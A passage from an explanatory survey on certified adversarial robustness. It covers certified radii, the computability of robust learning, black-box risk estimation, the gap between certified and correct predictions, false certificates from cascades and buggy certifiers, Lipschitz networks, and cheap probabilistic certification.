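For an attack on the test input, a certificate is a radius r such that the predictor gives every input within distance r of x the same label as x. The largest certificate is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. If a predictor learns the range 10.2 to 29.8 degrees, this radius is 4.8 at 15 degrees. At 10.1 degrees, the predictor wrongly answers "failure", and the radius is 0.1. Both radii can be computed from the learned range without knowing the true label.

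The exact radius therefore plays the same role as the optimal certificate for poisoning. If a learner attaches it to every prediction, certified correctness at radius r equals one minus the robust risk, by the same argument as before. With unlimited computation, the definitions therefore imply that robust and certified learning again coincide, even when every claim must be true.

As before, an input counts towards robust risk if the predictor labels it wrongly, if it lies in the margin area, or both. Ashtiani and colleagues use a seven-point example to show that robust risk depends on how much these two sets overlap. On the same distribution, two predictors each have an error of one third and a margin area of probability one third. The two sets coincide for one predictor, so its robust risk is one third. They overlap only partly for the other, so its robust risk is one half. Even a learner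 that knew both error rates and both margin probabilities exactly could not tell which predictor had the lower robust risk.

The differences come from what the adversary can reach.

| | Poisoned training data | Altered test input |
|---|---|---|
| What a claim describes | the learner, its seed and its training set | the trained predictor |
| Exact check by brute force | retrain on every possible training set | run the predictor on every nearby input |
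| What may already be altered when the user sees it | the training set | the test input |
| Effect on models trained on separate parts of the data | one altered example reaches one or two models | the altered input reaches every model |

Running a predictor takes much less computation than training one, but there are usually too many nearby inputs to try them all. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of work on one family of certifiable networks, notes that an exact check is NP-complete for common neural networks.

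As with poisoned data, if the adversary moved an input by at most r, a true claim of radius r on the altered input also covers the original. The user can be sure of seeing such a claim only if the clean input has a radius of 2r. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that if an adversary can insert words into a text, the claim on the received text must cover deletions.

### Learning without checking every predictor

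The exact radius is well defined, but it may be impossible to compute. In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) require the learner and its predictors to be programs that always finish. They found a class that such a learner can learn robustly, even though no program can compute the robust loss of every predictor in the class.

In their example, the inputs form rows. Row i begins with the i-th formula in a list of logical formulas, followed by a list of all possible proofs. The adversary can replace a formula with any proof in its row that proves it, and can replace any proof with the formula at the start of its row. Each predictor goes through the rows in order, labelling every input positive up to some cut-off and negative after it.

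Suppose the cut-off comes directly after formula i, so the formula is positive and all the proofs in its row are negative. The formula's label is then stable exactly when it has no proof. No program can decide this for every formula, so no program can compute the robust loss of every such predictor.

The learner avoids the problem by considering only cut-offs at the ends of rows. Every input in a row then has the same label, and the adversary cannot move an input out of its row, so robust loss equals ordinary loss, which is easy to compute.

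This restriction doesn't make the best predictor any worse. Moving a cut-off from the middle of a row to the end can't add errors on negative examples, because the formula at the start was already positive, so the adversary could already cause an error on any negative example in that row. The move can only help on positive examples. The learner therefore finds a predictor as good as the best in the whole class.

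So robust learning can be possible even when checking an arbitrary predictor is not. But the example does not separate robust learning from certified learning. The learner's own predictor gives the same label after every allowed exchange, so the learner can correctly claim that each of its predictions is robust. It succeeds by choosing a predictor that is easy to certify, much as partition and vote makes stability easy to prove by counting votes.

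Gourdeau and colleagues also found the reverse case, a class for which a program can compute the robust loss of any given predictor, but no program can properly learn the class in the agnostic setting. Each row now corresponds to a computer program, and from the start of a row the adversary can move to position k if that program is still running after k steps. Each predictor labels one row positive up to some cut-off and everything else negative.

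Suppose the only example is the start of a row, with a positive label. A predictor is robust on this example if its positive stretch covers every position the adversary can reach. An algorithm can check one predictor by running the row's program for a limited number of steps. But a proper learner that found a robust predictor whenever one existed could be used to decide whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program. An improper learner could predict positive everywhere on this example.

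### Checking someone else's predictor

The person who needs a guarantee often did not train the predictor. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system may be able to submit cases and see the answers, but not inspect the model. Ashtiani and colleagues ask how many queries such a user needs to estimate the predictor's robust risk on their own population. This guarantee concerns the overall risk, not individual predictions.

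Suppose the user knows that the predictor divides a plane with a straight line, and the adversary can move a point anywhere within a diamond around it. The user needs to query only the point and the diamond's four corners. If all five labels agree, the whole diamond lies on one side of the line. Under a standard bound, estimating the risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence requires 738 labelled test points, or 3,690 queries.

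If the adversary can instead move the point anywhere within a disc, no fixed number of queries is enough, because a line could cut off a sliver of the disc that contains none of the points the user tries.

A small tolerance γ solves this problem. The user accepts any estimate between the risk for discs of radius 1 and the risk for discs of radius 1 + γ, up to the usual sampling error. Querying the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles is then enough. The number of corners grows in proportion to 1/√γ, so the polygon needs 23 corners for a tolerance of 1% and 223 for 0.01%.

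Tolerance doesn't help with every class. Suppose each predictor labels a single point of the plane positive and every other point negative. This class has VC dimension 1, so by the theorem of Montasser and colleagues, it is robustly learnable. But the user could query any finite number of points without finding the positive one, and so could not tell which test inputs were close to it.

### What certified accuracy leaves out

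For attacks on test inputs, experimental papers usually report certified accuracy at a fixed radius, which counts only predictions that are both correct and certified. Without the correctness requirement, a predictor that gives every image the same label would score 100%.

This combined score does not show how often certified predictions are wrong. The table uses randomized smoothing results from Zargarbashi and colleagues. The ResNet and the vision transformer classify ImageNet photographs with a radius of 0.25, and the text model sorts news stories by topic with a radius of one edit.

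| Model | Certified | Certified and correct | Certified but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 64.91% | 53.61% | 11.30% |
| Vision transformer | 78.96% | 55.23% | 23.73% |
| Text model | 89.3% | 84.7% | 4.6% |

The two image models have almost the same certified accuracy, but about 30% of the transformer's certified predictions are wrong, compared with 17% of the ResNet's. A user who treated a certificate as a sign of correctness would make many more mistakes with the transformer.

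Certified accuracy can also be low for a robust predictor because a method's proofs are loose. Brau and colleagues therefore distinguish it from robust accuracy, the share of inputs whose labels really are correct and stable. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy if all claims on correct labels are true, but it can be far too high if some are false.

### False claims from true ones

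In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) found such overestimates in published results. Their definition of a sound certifier is the unconditional requirement that its claims be true for every input, whether or not the label is correct. They studied cascades, which run several certified models in a fixed order and return the first prediction that comes with a certificate. A cascade's claims can be false even if every model's own claims are true.

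Suppose two models for the seed problem certify their predictions against shifts of up to one degree. Model A wrongly predicts failure up to 15.7 degrees and germination above that. Model B predicts germination from 10 to 30 degrees. At 15 degrees, A cannot certify its prediction because its label changes within one degree, so the cascade returns B's certified prediction of germination. At 14.5 degrees, A can certify failure, so the cascade returns failure. The cascade's label changes with a shift of only half a degree, so its claim at 15 degrees that the label would hold for shifts of up to one degree was false.

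Mangal and colleagues showed that this happens often in real cascades. On MNIST digits, one cascade had a reported certified accuracy of 96.33%. For 88.71% of the images counted toward that figure, they found an altered image within the certified distance that received a different label. The cascade's robust accuracy was therefore at most 11.17%, while the best single model in it had a valid certified accuracy of 95.54%. For cascades trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, they found false claims for 3% to 18% of the images counted as certified and correct. All the false claims came with correct labels, so they violated even the conditional requirement.

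A vote can combine the models safely, but it has to use each model's certificate because an altered input reaches every model at once. A model with a true certificate keeps its label, while one without a certificate might switch to any other label. The winning label is safe if its certified votes outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any single rival.

In a thought experiment by Mangal and colleagues, three models are each correct and certified on 50 of 100 inputs, and for 75 of the inputs, two of the models are correct and certified. A majority vote of the three models then has a certified accuracy of 75%. The researchers found such gains hard to achieve on real datasets, because the models must be robust on different inputs but still overlap enough to form majorities.

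Errors in software can also make claims false. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier certification programs were unsound in some circumstances, in ways that could be exploited. They wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that supports machine-checked proofs, and proved that it meets its specification.

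### True claims on wrong labels

An adversary can also mislead a user without making any claim false. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images by more than the certified distance while keeping them natural-looking. The classifiers mislabelled these images and still issued large certificates. Ghiasi and colleagues call the certificates "spoofed", but they are true, because all images close to an altered one receive the same wrong label.

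The same thing can happen with temperatures. Suppose a predictor uses the true range of 10 to 30 degrees, and an adversary changes a reading from 12 to 7. The predictor answers "failure" with a true radius of almost 3. A user who assumes that readings are off by at most one degree would wrongly conclude that the original reading also led to failure. The error comes from the user's assumption, as it would if an adversary had poisoned more training examples than the user thought possible.

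A large radius does not reliably show whether an image has been altered. Ghiasi and colleagues tested randomized smoothing at four noise levels on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger average radii than natural images at every level. On ImageNet, this was true only at the lowest level, and the natural images had clearly larger radii at the other two.

*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out that a certificate does not show whether an input is clean or altered, because both kinds can receive one. It also shows that an attacker who can see the certified radii can use them to succeed with smaller changes to the input.

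### Certificates from a single run

The networks that Brau and colleagues review make true claims cheap to compute. They limit how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. This limit is the Lipschitz constant L: if the input moves by a distance t, the list of scores moves by at most Lt. When both distances are the usual straight-line ones, the certified radius is

r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

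If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 3.1 and 2.4, the predicted label cannot change within a distance of 0.49. The calculation requires only one run of the network and does not use the true label. In exact arithmetic, it is valid for every input.

L is hard to determine and to keep small. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid upper limit on L, but for ten layers with a constant of 2 each, that limit is 1,024, which makes the certified radius tiny. Most designs therefore give every layer a constant of at most 1. Training must then produce large gaps between the scores, since a network with narrow gaps can be certified if its constant is known but is still not robust.

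If the estimate of L is too low, the claimed radii are too large. If the true constant were 1 and a program used 0.5, every radius would double. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a common way to calculate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too low. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also make a claim false even when the theorem behind it is correct.

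Such networks are still less accurate than smoothing on difficult images. Zargarbashi and colleagues list certified accuracies on ImageNet, at a radius of about 0.14, of 41.2% for the best Lipschitz network in their comparison and 56.08% for smoothing with 2,000 runs per image. The attention layers in transformers are not Lipschitz, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

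Brau and colleagues stress that all these certificates establish stability, not correctness, and that "no current paradigm comes close" to certifying correctness. That is a fair description of neural networks in practice, but the robustly reliable learners of Balcan and colleagues guarantee correct labels if the true function belongs to a known class.

### Allowing a small share of false claims

The cheap test of Zargarbashi and colleagues, which may falsely approve a limited share of inputs, approves a prediction when the network's score on one noisy copy of the input is above a threshold. They choose the threshold so that, for any attack within the allowed distance,

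Pr( the test approves the input and the attack has changed its label ) ≤ α.

To set the threshold, they run the compute-intensive certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. An image that passes cannot lead to a false approval, so only approvals among the remaining images count. Since an attack could make approval more likely, the target for these images must be stricter than the limit α. With 499 images, a limit of 5%, a radius of 0.14 and their usual amount of noise, their formula lowers the target to about 2.7%, so the test may approve at most 12 images that the compute-intensive certificate rejects. This helps explain why the false-approval rate they measured was less than half the limit.

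The method needs 51 runs per image instead of 2,000. It uses 50 of them to choose the label, so total computation falls by a smaller factor than computation for certification alone. A system can also use the slower certificate whenever the faster test rejects an image. This certifies about as many images as smoothing does, but reduces total computation only by a factor of 2.4.

Both this guarantee and the conditional requirement permit some false claims, but they restrict them differently.

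| | Conditional requirement | Limit on the average share |
|---|---|---|
| False claims on correct labels | none | allowed within the limit |
| False claims on wrong labels | any number | allowed within the limit |
| Data needed to test it | labelled inputs | unlabelled inputs |

In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, 300 fragile predictions were correct and 50 were wrong. The conditional requirement would permit false claims only on the 50 wrong ones. A 1% limit would permit false claims on any 100 of the 350 fragile predictions, and a 5% limit would permit them on all 350. For someone investigating a wrong prediction, either limit could be as unhelpful as the conditional requirement, because the claims on all 50 wrong and fragile predictions could be false.

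The limit also applies only on average, over both test inputs and the images used to set the threshold. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the rate can be higher for particular kinds of image, and that the guarantee assumes the adversary does not control which clean images arrive. An adversary who could choose those images might submit only ones that the test falsely approves.
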